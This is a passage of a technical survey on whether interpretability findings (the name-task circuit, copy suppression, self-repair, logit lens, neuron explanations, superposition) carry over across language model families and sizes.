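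The researchers chose the 80% as a threshold, whereas the 87% in GPT-2 small was a measurement. The two figures were also computed with different replacements for the parts outside the circuit, so they do not show that one circuit is more faithful than the other. A circuit can reach 80% without backup heads, so it may omit them.

The relevant heads formed at similar points in training across model sizes. Induction heads formed soon after 2 billion training tokens in most models, and name movers formed between 2 and 8 billion, just before or while the models learned the task. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the logits of words that have already occurred, formed over the same period but at varying speeds. The models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned the task fastest, while the larger models, with 6.9 and 12 billion, learned it at about the same pace as Pythia-160M.

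The heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which promotes the next item in a sequence such as "Friday" after "Thursday", lost that function towards the end of training just as a head in the last layer gained it. The model's performance stayed steady through such changes. A finding about a particular head can therefore stop being true as the same model trains further. In larger models, the set of components in a circuit was generally more stable.

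### How to score the similarity of two algorithms

To check whether the algorithm survived these changes, Tigges and colleagues first worked out the final circuit in Pythia-160M by hand. They then calculated three scores, one for each link in the chain, for models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each score is the share of an effect that comes from heads of the expected kind:

score = Σ |e(h)| over heads of the expected kind ÷ Σ |e(h)| over all heads,

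where e(h) is the effect of head *h* on the logit difference through the next step in the circuit. For the first score, the expected heads are the name movers and copy-suppression heads, and the effect is the one they have directly on the output. The second score measures how much of the influence on the name movers comes from S-inhibition heads. The third measures how much of the influence on the S-inhibition heads comes from induction and duplicate-token heads.

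The first score stayed above 70%, and the others were generally above 50%. None changed dramatically when individual heads swapped roles. The scores come from interventions on the connections between heads, not just from attention patterns, so they are good evidence that the main steps are the same at each size.

However, the scores would not reveal several kinds of difference. With a score of 55%, almost half of the influence comes from heads outside the expected classes, which could be doing something else. The total also covers only attention heads, so a larger model could do part of the work in its MLP layers without lowering any score. The first and third scores each combine two kinds of head, so they can stay the same while one kind replaces the other.

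This last problem did arise in Pythia-160M, which has no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, while the larger models do. Its third score can still be high because induction heads detect the repetition instead. Tigges and colleagues regard this as a small difference within an overall similarity, which seems fair for this task, since both kinds of head point to the same earlier name. But someone who studied only Pythia-160M would have missed a class of heads found in both GPT-2 small and the larger Pythia models.

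The way the heads represent the position of the first "John" probably differs too, because GPT-2 adds positions to the residual stream and Pythia does not. The three scores would be the same either way, because they only measure which heads influence which.

Larger models also tended to use larger circuits. Tigges and colleagues correlated model size with the number of components in each circuit, averaged over all checkpoints. The correlation was 0.72 for both the name task and verb agreement, 0.9 for the task with years and 0.6 for pronouns. They infer that additional heads share the existing roles instead of becoming more specialised. But the suite has only six model sizes in this range, so a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the task with years meets that threshold. The smallest model also never learned the name task, so its circuit size for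 that task means little.

### Heads that suppress names

The negative heads are the clearest case of a component whose effect on the task differs between models. *Copy Suppression* (2023) gives a more general account of the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small. If the earlier layers already predict a word that has appeared before in the text, these heads attend to the earlier occurrence and lower the word's logit. In "All's fair in love and war", for example, such a head would act at "and", where the model might otherwise predict "love" again.

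On the name task in GPT-2 small, this mechanism hurts performance. The name movers have made "Mary" the leading prediction, and "Mary" is in the text, so the negative heads push it down. In Pythia, Tigges and colleagues found that both names are already strong predictions before the copy-suppression heads act. The heads push down the name that occurs more often, "John", which helps. The head in GPT-2 medium also lowers "John", so the difference is not simply between GPT-2 and Pythia. A researcher relying on GPT-2 small would recognise these heads in the other models but wrongly expect ablating them to raise the logit difference.

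Copy suppression also helps explain why models compensate for missing heads. If a researcher ablates the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads suppress it less, which offsets part of the damage. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads resulted from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. *Copy Suppression* reports the same mechanism in GPT-2 medium and, more weakly, in Pythia models that were trained without dropout, so some self-repair should occur even without this training method.

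### Three models of about the same size

The Pythia study covers only one family of models, so it doesn't show whether the circuit depends on that family's design or training data. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and OLMoE, which each use about a billion parameters per token. OLMo is another family with public training data, and OLMoE is its mixture-of-experts version, in which Li and colleagues looked for grokking. All three gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on at least 99.6% of prompts.

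Xu picked out groups of heads by their attention patterns and ablated each group. The table shows the change in how often the model ranked the right name above all other tokens.

| Model | Accuracy, intact | Previous-token heads ablated | Induction heads ablated | Name movers ablated | S-inhibition heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 90.4% | −82 points | −1 | +7 | −33 |
| OLMo-1B | 87.8% | +6 | −3 | −17 | −32 |
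| OLMoE | 58.6% | +26 | −1 | −18 | +1 |

A different group mattered most in each model. Xu found the same inconsistency on three other tasks and concluded that the method of finding circuits transfers between models, but the circuits themselves do not.

On the name task, these results are weaker evidence against a shared algorithm than they appear. Ablating all three name movers in GPT-2 small reduced the logit difference by only 5%, so by this test they would hardly seem to matter either. Backup heads could explain why ablating the name movers in Pythia-1B did no harm. When Xu ablated the name movers and S-inhibition heads together, Pythia-1B's accuracy fell by 53 points and it ranked the wrong name higher on average, as expected from the original circuit. In OLMoE, ablating the S-inhibition heads left the top prediction unchanged but reduced the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, so these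 heads were serving their usual function. Xu also selected name movers by where they attend, without checking that they copy.

The importance of each group differs greatly among models that use the same number of parameters per token, so size cannot be the main reason. Training data, architecture and random seed could each explain the differences, because Xu tested only one model of each kind. A researcher who compared GPT-2 small only with OLMoE could easily have attributed the differences to scale.

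Xu also reports that GPT-2 small cannot do the task, since it ranked the right name above the other one on only 57% of prompts. Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%. Zhang and colleagues found only 225 errors in 26,000 prompts, and both this and ronakrm's count agree with the higher figure. Xu used a single sentence pattern that closely resembles the original example, so the low figure is more likely due to some detail of the prompts than to a real inability.

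### Success or failure of transfer

Whether finding the same algorithm in different heads counts as a success depends on which claims a researcher wants to carry over to another model. On Trott's axes, the functional and relational claims mostly carry over from GPT-2 small to Pythia-2.8B. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use that information to steer attention, and others copy the remaining name. The developmental claim holds within Pythia. Claims about particular heads don't carry over between these two models, and wouldn't between any others.

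This kind of success is useful to someone trying to understand a new model. Tigges and colleagues knew which kinds of head to look for and how to test for them, and Merullo and colleagues could predict the effect of an intervention before trying it. Knowing what to look for also creates a bias, because a search for name movers will usually find some heads that qualify. It would be a warning sign if heads outside the known classes had a large share of the influence, and some of the Pythia scores are consistent with that.

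For someone who wants to monitor or edit a particular model, this result is closer to a failure. They need to know which heads to change, whether each one helps or hurts, and what happens when the model makes a mistake. The first two have to be worked out again for each model, and the original circuit mostly does not explain mistakes even in GPT-2 small. Venkatesh has since tested the name task on Qwen2.5 and Pythia-6.9B, but mainly to measure how concentrated the circuit is.

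The choice of tasks also limits what we can conclude about large models from these results. Tigges and colleagues chose all four of their tasks because small models can do them, and every Pythia model above 70 million parameters performed about equally well by the end of training. A larger model therefore gains little on these tasks from learning a different algorithm. The coloured objects task is the closest to an exception, because GPT-2 small does poorly on it and GPT-2 medium gets only half the answers right. But the answer is still one of three words in the prompt, and the model only needs to copy the right one. None of these studies traces a circuit for a task that small models cannot do at all, where a larger model would benefit most from a different algorithm.

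## Whether circuits spread out as models grow, or as architectures change

Researchers usually expect larger models to spread each computation over more components, including spare ones, but Venkatesh expects attention design to matter more than size. The circuits that Tigges and colleagues found in Pythia did tend to get larger as the models grew, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

The answer depends partly on whether one counts the heads a model needs to do a task or the heads that must be removed to break it. If ten heads work in sequence and each needs the one before it, the model needs all ten, but removing any one breaks the task. If any of the ten can do the task alone, the model needs only one, and breaking the task means removing all ten. The number of heads in a circuit can also give a different impression from their share of the model. The 26 heads of the name circuit are 18% of the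 heads in GPT-2 small, but would be only 0.5% of the heads in a model with 5,120.

### Multiple-choice questions in a 70-billion-parameter model

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, looked for a circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model with 80 layers of 64 heads. They chose a task that smaller models could not do, answering MMLU exam questions with the letter A, B, C or D. Chinchilla gave the right letter 68% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter model of the same family scored 26%, about chance, but 32% when scored on the text of the answers. It could apparently identify some correct answers but not match them to letters. Lieberum and colleagues think this may be because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text, rather than because the task is inherently hard.

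They concentrated on the last steps of the computation. For each head and MLP layer, they calculated the direct effect, which is how much its output raises the logit of the correct letter when nothing else changes. 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers), less than 1% of those in the model, accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect. When they replaced the outputs of all 45 with those from a second question, Chinchilla mostly gave the second question's answer.

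The standard tools therefore worked at this size, and the output end of the circuit was fairly concentrated. But the team traced the earlier steps only provisionally and used six subjects on which Chinchilla did particularly well.

Establishing what the heads represent was harder. The most important ones, the correct letter heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it. Lieberum and colleagues could compress these heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without losing performance. They guessed that the three dimensions encode a position in a list, such as "second item", and tested this by changing the prompts.

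Replacing the line breaks with semicolons made little difference. When the labels were random letters such as O, E, B and P, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did poorly and these heads did not seem to contribute. "Position in a list" therefore explains only part of what the heads do. The name circuit in GPT-2 small also explained much less on unusual prompts, so the problem is not clearly due to model size.

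### Self-repair after ablation

The two components with the largest direct effects in Chinchilla had much less effect on the answer when Lieberum and colleagues patched them individually. The team could not fully explain this. One possible reason is self-repair, in which later layers compensate for the change, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. If self-repair increased with size, each head in a large model would seem to matter less, and circuits would look more spread out.

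McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found strong self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family. They ablated whole attention layers while the model completed 1,209 factual statements. For layers in the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual, and the rest came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading prediction but lowered it less after the ablation. Like Pythia, this model had no dropout during training, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

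The negative heads in GPT-2 small work much like these MLP layers. *Copy Suppression* attributes 39% of the self-repair on the name task to two of these heads.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-7B on ordinary text. They defined

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

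For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in the later layers of models from every family and size they tested, but it was incomplete and could range from almost none to full compensation for a head, depending on the token.

Neither study shows that self-repair increases with model size. Rushing and Nanda reported no such trend, and their results can't be compared with the 70% figure, which comes from ablating whole layers on factual prompts.

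Some self-repair involves no spare component at all. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a scaling factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and everything else counts for more. For a head whose output no later layer reads,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

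If S/S′ is 1.02 and the correct token leads another by 10 logits, the first term restores 0.2 logits of that lead. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that this offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect. Setting a head's output to zero can change the scaling factor especially strongly. A researcher could mistake this side effect of ablation for redundancy in the model.

### How many heads it takes to break a task

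Venkatesh compared three sizes each of Pythia (multi-head attention) and Qwen2.5 (grouped-query attention) on the name task, copying from a sequence of random tokens, and recalling simple facts. Venkatesh ablated heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to remove 80% of the model's performance.

| Model | Query heads affected per ablation | Name task | Random tokens | Facts that model knows | Facts all three sizes know |
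|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1 | 5 | more than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Qwen2.5 needed fewer ablations in every column, which is Venkatesh's main evidence that attention design matters. The table's figure of one ablation for facts in Qwen2.5-0.5B is uncertain, because Venkatesh's text gives eight.

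The Pythia results also do not support the usual expectation about size. On the name task, two to five ablations were enough at every size. On the shared facts, the number of ablations fell from 135 to 50 and then rose to 93 as the models grew, but as a share of all heads it fell from 94% to 13% to 9%. Venkatesh's choice of facts mattered more than size. Pythia-6.9B needed four ablations on the full set of facts it could recall, but 93 on the easier shared set.

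This is consistent with the finding that Pythia's circuits grow, because a circuit can gain components and still depend on the same two or three heads. Tigges and colleagues counted the components they had to keep for the model to perform the task, while Venkatesh counted how many had to be disabled to break it.

The random-token result for Pythia-160M is doubtful. Venkatesh found no working induction circuit in that model, but *Reading Without a Reader* reports that ablating the model's top induction head significantly reduced copying.

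### Is attention design the cause?

The differences in training between Pythia and Qwen2.5 are not the only problem with this comparison.

Each ablation removed different amounts from the two families. In Qwen2.5 it removed six or seven query heads, which is half the attention heads in a layer of the two smaller models and a quarter in the largest. Counted in query heads, breaking the name task took six or seven in Qwen2.5 and two to five in Pythia, so Qwen2.5 was no more concentrated on that task. Its apparently greater concentration on random tokens could also disappear under this count. Most of the difference on facts would remain, because breaking that task in Pythia usually took between 36 and 135 heads.

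The Pythia models also gave the right name only a slightly higher logit than the wrong one to begin with. Their average logit difference was between 0.29 and 0.55, compared with the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small. When the difference is this small, even a minor disturbance can remove 80% of it.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, the most important heads for both names and facts were in layer 0, the first layer. Removing that layer's attention reduced accuracy on facts by 97% and 93%, respectively. Every later layer uses the first layer's output, so the removal may have damaged the models' processing of text in general. That would also explain why two unrelated tasks seem to share a bottleneck.

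As a control, Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer, which did no harm. This shows that not every ablation is destructive, but it does not show that the damage from removing heads at layer 0 is specific to the tasks. A better control would be to remove those heads and measure the loss on unrelated text.

Qwen2.5-0.5B provides better evidence of a concentrated circuit for the name task. Removing its most important heads made the model prefer the wrong name, and because those heads were in the last layer, removing them could not disrupt any later attention layer.

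*Convergence Without Understanding* seems to report the opposite effect, that single heads mattered less under grouped-query attention. Its measure was the share of correct answers that changed when the most influential single head was ablated. This was 43 to 63% in four models labelled as using multi-head attention, but only 20% in two models with grouped-query attention.

Both results could be true, because the two experiments removed different things. One query head might matter little even if the keys and values it shares with six others matter a great deal. A simpler explanation is that two of the four models labelled multi-head, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, are in the wrong group, since Venkatesh describes the whole Qwen2.5 family as using grouped-query attention. Moving them gives 20%, 20%, 43% and 63% for grouped-query attention and 43% and 47% for multi-head attention, so the contrast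 disappears. The highest figure, 63% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, also fits Venkatesh's claim that this model depends on a few places.

The experiment was also small, with 30 problems per model and heads from only three layers. It measured the heads' general importance, since removing a head can disrupt much more than the reasoning needed for one answer. Neither study is good evidence about the effect of attention design.

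### Where models store facts

Other differences between model families are easier to separate from size. In 2022, Meng and colleagues located factual recall in GPT models mainly in MLP layers, at the last token of the subject (for example, the last token of "Eiffel Tower"). Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the method on 17 models with between 124 million and 14 billion parameters. They added noise to the subject so that the model could no longer recall the fact, then restored one activation at a time and measured

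indirect effect = P(correct answer, with activation restored) − P(correct answer, without it).

Restoring early MLP layers helped most in GPT and Llama models, but in Qwen2.5 restoring early attention layers also had a large effect. Size does not explain the difference, because it appeared between GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which both have about 1.5 billion parameters. Attention design alone does not explain it either, because Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 both use grouped-query attention.

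DeepSeek made versions of R1 by further training Qwen and Llama models. The Qwen-based versions behaved like Qwen and the Llama-based version behaved like Llama, so the difference between the two families seems to remain after further training.

Choe and colleagues got a different result from a second test, in which they held one part of a layer at its noisy value while restoring the rest. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, doing this to the most important attention layers removed only 8% of the effect, compared with 84% for MLP layers. They argue that information can bypass a blocked attention layer, so they prefer a third test. In that test, they set the output of five consecutive attention or MLP layers to zero at the subject's last token and counted how many of the model's top 50 predictions were related to the subject.

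Blocking early attention substantially reduced this count in most Qwen models, but also in Llama-3.2-3B, and one of the Qwen-based DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results. The most cautious reading is that Qwen2.5 relies on both early attention and MLP layers, and that it relies on early attention more than GPT-2 does. Editing a fact in Qwen2.5 by changing only its MLP layers, as methods developed on GPT models do, may therefore miss part of the mechanism.

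### Reading a model layer by layer

The logit lens is a simple way to see what a model would predict if it stopped early. It takes the residual stream *h* after some layer and treats it as if it were the final one:

logits = LayerNorm(h) · W,

where *W* is the matrix that the model uses to produce its logits. In GPT-2, the predictions move fairly steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer, which made the logit lens a popular tool.

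The logit lens works badly on several model families other than GPT-2. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that it gave no plausible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the last token the model had read. OPT-125M is almost exactly the size of GPT-2 small, so a researcher who tested only GPT-2 small would have been misled by the choice of family.

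The logit lens assumes that every layer represents information in the same way as the final layer, but representations drift from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues corrected for this by training a matrix *A* and a vector *b* for each layer, so that the logit lens applied to *Ah + b*, where *h* is the layer's hidden state, matches the model's final output as closely as possible. This tuned lens gave better predictions than the logit lens in models with up to 20 billion parameters. A trained lens could pick up information that the model does not use, so they also removed the directions that most influenced the lens. Removing these directions tended to have a large effect on the model's own output too.

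Even when a researcher correctly reads what one layer writes, the next layer may remove some of it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, these vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The cosine similarity of unrelated random vectors with 4,096 dimensions is typically within about 0.02 of zero. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.

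Patrawala and colleagues found no such pattern in GPT-2 or in Microsoft's Phi models, and suggest that dropout may be the reason. Size is an unlikely explanation, since the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 has the pattern and the largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters. Training length may matter, though. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by about 0.5 trillion tokens. Pythia models, which they did not test, were trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens. GPT-2 and Pythia, the two families that researchers have studied most closely, may therefore both lack a mechanism that is common in newer models.

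### Training models to have small circuits

Researchers can also train a model so that its circuits stay small. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers in which most weights, the numbers that connect one part of the network to another, were zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

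They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task well when every other node's value was replaced with its average. A node here is much smaller than an attention head, for example a single neuron or one channel of a head. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in an ordinary model with the same loss on its training text.

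The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the string. Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets, and the full model did make this mistake.

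When Gao and colleagues made their sparse models wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the models improved at predicting text and their circuits became smaller. A larger model therefore need not have more tangled circuits. But this is an unusual kind of growth, because the extra parameters are all zeros and only give the model more choice about where to put its connections. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is fewer than GPT-2 small has. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

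For this reason, Gao and colleagues do not expect to train leading models this way. They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with extra networks that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. The ordinary model had only four layers, and the method worked less well on a second task.

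## Whether single neurons become harder to explain

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads but 36,864 neurons, far too many for researchers to inspect one at a time. In 2023, OpenAI tried to address this by having one language model explain another's neurons. The project also produced the best-known evidence that neurons become harder to explain as models grow.

### How GPT-4 explains a neuron

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL, the version of GPT-2 with about 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 first reads excerpts of text marked with the neuron's activations and writes a short description. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* gives the example "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". GPT-4 then simulates the neuron, which means that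 it sees only the description and some text and predicts the activation at each token. The score of the explanation is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations:

score = corr(simulated activations, real activations).

A score of 1 means the two rise and fall together exactly, and a score of 0 means the description is no help.

Most explanations scored poorly. OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but it did not find most of those neurons very interesting. By a looser standard, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* counts 5,203 neurons (1.7%) whose descriptions captured more than half of the variation in their activations.

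Bills and colleagues also varied the size of each model in the procedure. Larger explainers wrote somewhat better descriptions, and larger simulators made better predictions. But scores "plummet" as the explained model gets larger, according to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, an overview of this research.

OpenAI suggested that later layers may be harder to explain. Larger models usually have more layers, so more of their neurons are far from the input, where they may respond to the meaning of a whole passage and not just to particular words. If depth is the only reason neurons in larger models are harder to explain, the first few layers of a large model should score about as well as those of a small one.

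### Confident explanations that are wrong

An explanation can score high and still be wrong. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 300 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation, put these into sentences and checked whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron and checked whether those fit the explanation.

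Only 64% of the phrases that fit a neuron's description activated the neuron, and only 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron fit its description. One neuron, described as "days of the week", activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. It also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

The scores rarely reflected such errors because each was based on only ten excerpts, five containing the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" but the description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong half the time, but this affects the score only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance of that is about 0.5%.

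Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, so a description that fits a neuron's strong activations can fail their test because of weak ones that barely affect the model. They also found almost no correlation (−0.1) between the original scores and their own, but every neuron in the sample had an original score between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a correlation hard to detect.

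In a second test, they checked whether the model uses the neuron for the concept in the description. For example, they ran the model on "The year after 2023 is", replaced a "years" neuron's value with its value from a different prompt, and checked whether the answer changed to match. They found little or no such effect. This is limited evidence against the descriptions, because other neurons may do the same job. Both tests covered only GPT-2 XL, so they show that the score is unreliable but not whether it becomes less reliable in larger models.

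### The neurons, the explainer or the score

The drop in scores could come from the neurons themselves, from the model that describes them, or from the way Bills and colleagues calculated the score. GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people, and more capable explainers did better. The same explainer might therefore fail on a larger model's neurons because they respond to subtler things, even if each neuron has a single clear function.

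In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect explanation to get harder as models become more capable. To describe which texts activate a feature, an explainer has to approximate everything the model has computed up to that point, which may be very difficult for a highly capable model. The feature's effect on the output may still be simple. They found a feature in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model that makes words about reputation more likely, but the text that activates it has no simple description.

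A neuron can respond to inputs that seem unrelated yet have the same effect on the output each time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to the output for both a question about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and one about the author of a Gospel (John). An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron does not mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

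A neuron may also have several functions that one short description cannot cover. *NeuronScope* (2026) tries to solve this by sorting a neuron's activations into groups by meaning, then checking each group's description against the neuron's real activations and revising it. The choice of examples also affects how much a description covers. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the strongest activations tend to be specific but miss much of what a feature responds to, while those based on the full range of activations can be too vague to mean anything.

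*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Nick Cammarata, who had the original idea for the OpenAI project, estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one of the two signs, positive or negative, that a neuron's activation can have. Cammarata calls the estimate preliminary and says it depends on what counts as one job. In GPT-2 XL, which is about one-twentieth the size of Qwen3-32B, the OpenAI project could explain only 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. These figures don't establish that neurons become easier to explain as models grow, because the explainer, the method, the architecture and the standard for success also changed, and such differences can greatly affect the results.

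### Neurons in OPT, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters

Researchers can avoid the explainer by counting what activates each neuron. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) did this for OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's neurons output exactly zero when inactive, so it is easy to tell whether a neuron is active.

In the first half of each model, many neurons were never active across a sample of more than 20 million tokens of varied text. Voita and colleagues call these neurons dead, although some may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. The larger models generally had more dead neurons, and in some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model over 70% were dead. The other neurons in the first half were also active less often in the larger models than in the smaller ones.

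Many of these remaining neurons detect particular tokens. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it was active at least 95% of the time when one of them appeared. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons. One responds to "weather" with or without a capital letter or a leading space, and another to "he", "him" and "himself". Over 80% of the token detectors lower the logits of the tokens they detect, which helps the model replace its representation of the current token with a prediction of the next one.

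Larger models had more token detectors, the opposite of what the falling GPT-4 scores suggest. Voita and colleagues suggest that the number of simple word patterns is limited, so a model with more neurons can have separate neurons for more of them. Later layers deal with finer distinctions of meaning, which far outnumber the available neurons. Voita and colleagues did not look for token detectors in the second half of the models, where almost every neuron was alive. Their results are therefore compatible with OpenAI's suggestion that the difficulty lies in later layers.

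They also found neurons whose activation depends on a token's position in the text and hardly at all on its content. To find them, they calculated how much information the position gives about whether the neuron is active:

I = (1/T) Σₚ [fₚ log(fₚ/f) + (1 − fₚ) log((1 − fₚ)/(1 − f))],

where fₚ is how often the neuron is active at position *p*, f is its average over all positions, and T is the length of the text (2,048 tokens). They selected neurons with a value above 0.05. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons switch on and off at regular intervals, and together they cover every position without any redundancy. These regular patterns were the most common kind of positional neuron in models below 6.7 billion parameters, but the larger models did not have them.

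Training may partly explain why this finding from small models seems to fail in larger ones. When Voita and colleagues trained their own 125-million-parameter models, the regular patterns were present after 300,000 training batches but not after 50,000 or 150,000. All the OPT models were trained on the same text, so the larger ones had far fewer training tokens per parameter. They might have developed the same patterns with more training.

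Unlike the other OPT models, the 350-million-parameter model had no dead neurons, and its neurons did not specialise in a few tokens. It also applies layer normalisation after each attention and MLP block, while the others apply it before. This design difference is a more likely cause than size, because the 125-million-parameter model is even smaller but resembles the large models more closely. A researcher who compared only the 350-million-parameter model with the 66-billion-parameter one would see a dramatic difference and could attribute it to size.

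Gurnee and colleagues (2023) studied Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse probes, simple classifiers that read only a few neurons, to detect more than 100 properties of text, such as whether it is in French. On average, larger models represented these properties in fewer neurons, but not every property followed the trend. Some gained a dedicated neuron in larger models, some split into more specific features, and others hardly changed.

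### Superposition outside toy models

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in toy models. Their main evidence for it in large language models was that neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare, which could have other causes.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found more direct evidence in open language models. They examined the matrix that turns the final vector into logits, which has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. These vectors overlapped roughly as much as a toy model with strong superposition predicts. However, some overlap is unavoidable, because tens of thousands of token vectors cannot all be at right angles in a space of a few thousand dimensions. The result also concerns the residual stream, so it does not show that the model packs unrelated features into the same neurons.

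Cammarata now rejects superposition as the reason early researchers found neurons so confusing. One of the original examples of superposition was the car feature in *Zoom In*, which an image network seemed to spread over dog neurons. Cammarata found that circuit with Olah in 2019 but now considers the interpretation a mistake, because no later neuron reads the car from that combination of dog neurons.

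The essay's other main evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image network with almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also interpretable. The smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as cars in general, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds of car.

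On this account, a neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things usually started with one meaning and extended it. One language model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". If this is typical, larger models should have more specific neurons, not more confusing ones. But the controlled comparison of sizes is for image networks, and Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. The essay is good evidence that architecture can make neurons seem harder to explain than they need to be, but whether large language models store unrelated features in the same neurons remains open.

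### Directions and sparse autoencoder features

If neurons are the wrong unit, other directions in the same model should be easier to explain. Bills and colleagues tested this by searching for weighted combinations of neurons that GPT-4 could describe well. In layer 10, where they compared the two, these directions scored 0.718 on average and the neurons 0.147. GPT-4's limits as an explainer cannot fully account for the neurons' low scores, since it could explain some directions in the same layer. But the search selected directions for their high scores, so it does not show that the model uses them.

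Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) avoid this problem because they choose directions by how well they reconstruct the model's activations. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that SAE features were clearer than neurons in a one-layer transformer, whose neurons were rated on a scale from 0 to 14. Cammarata reports that the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not think of an explanation. Neurons were already very hard to explain in one of the smallest language models studied.

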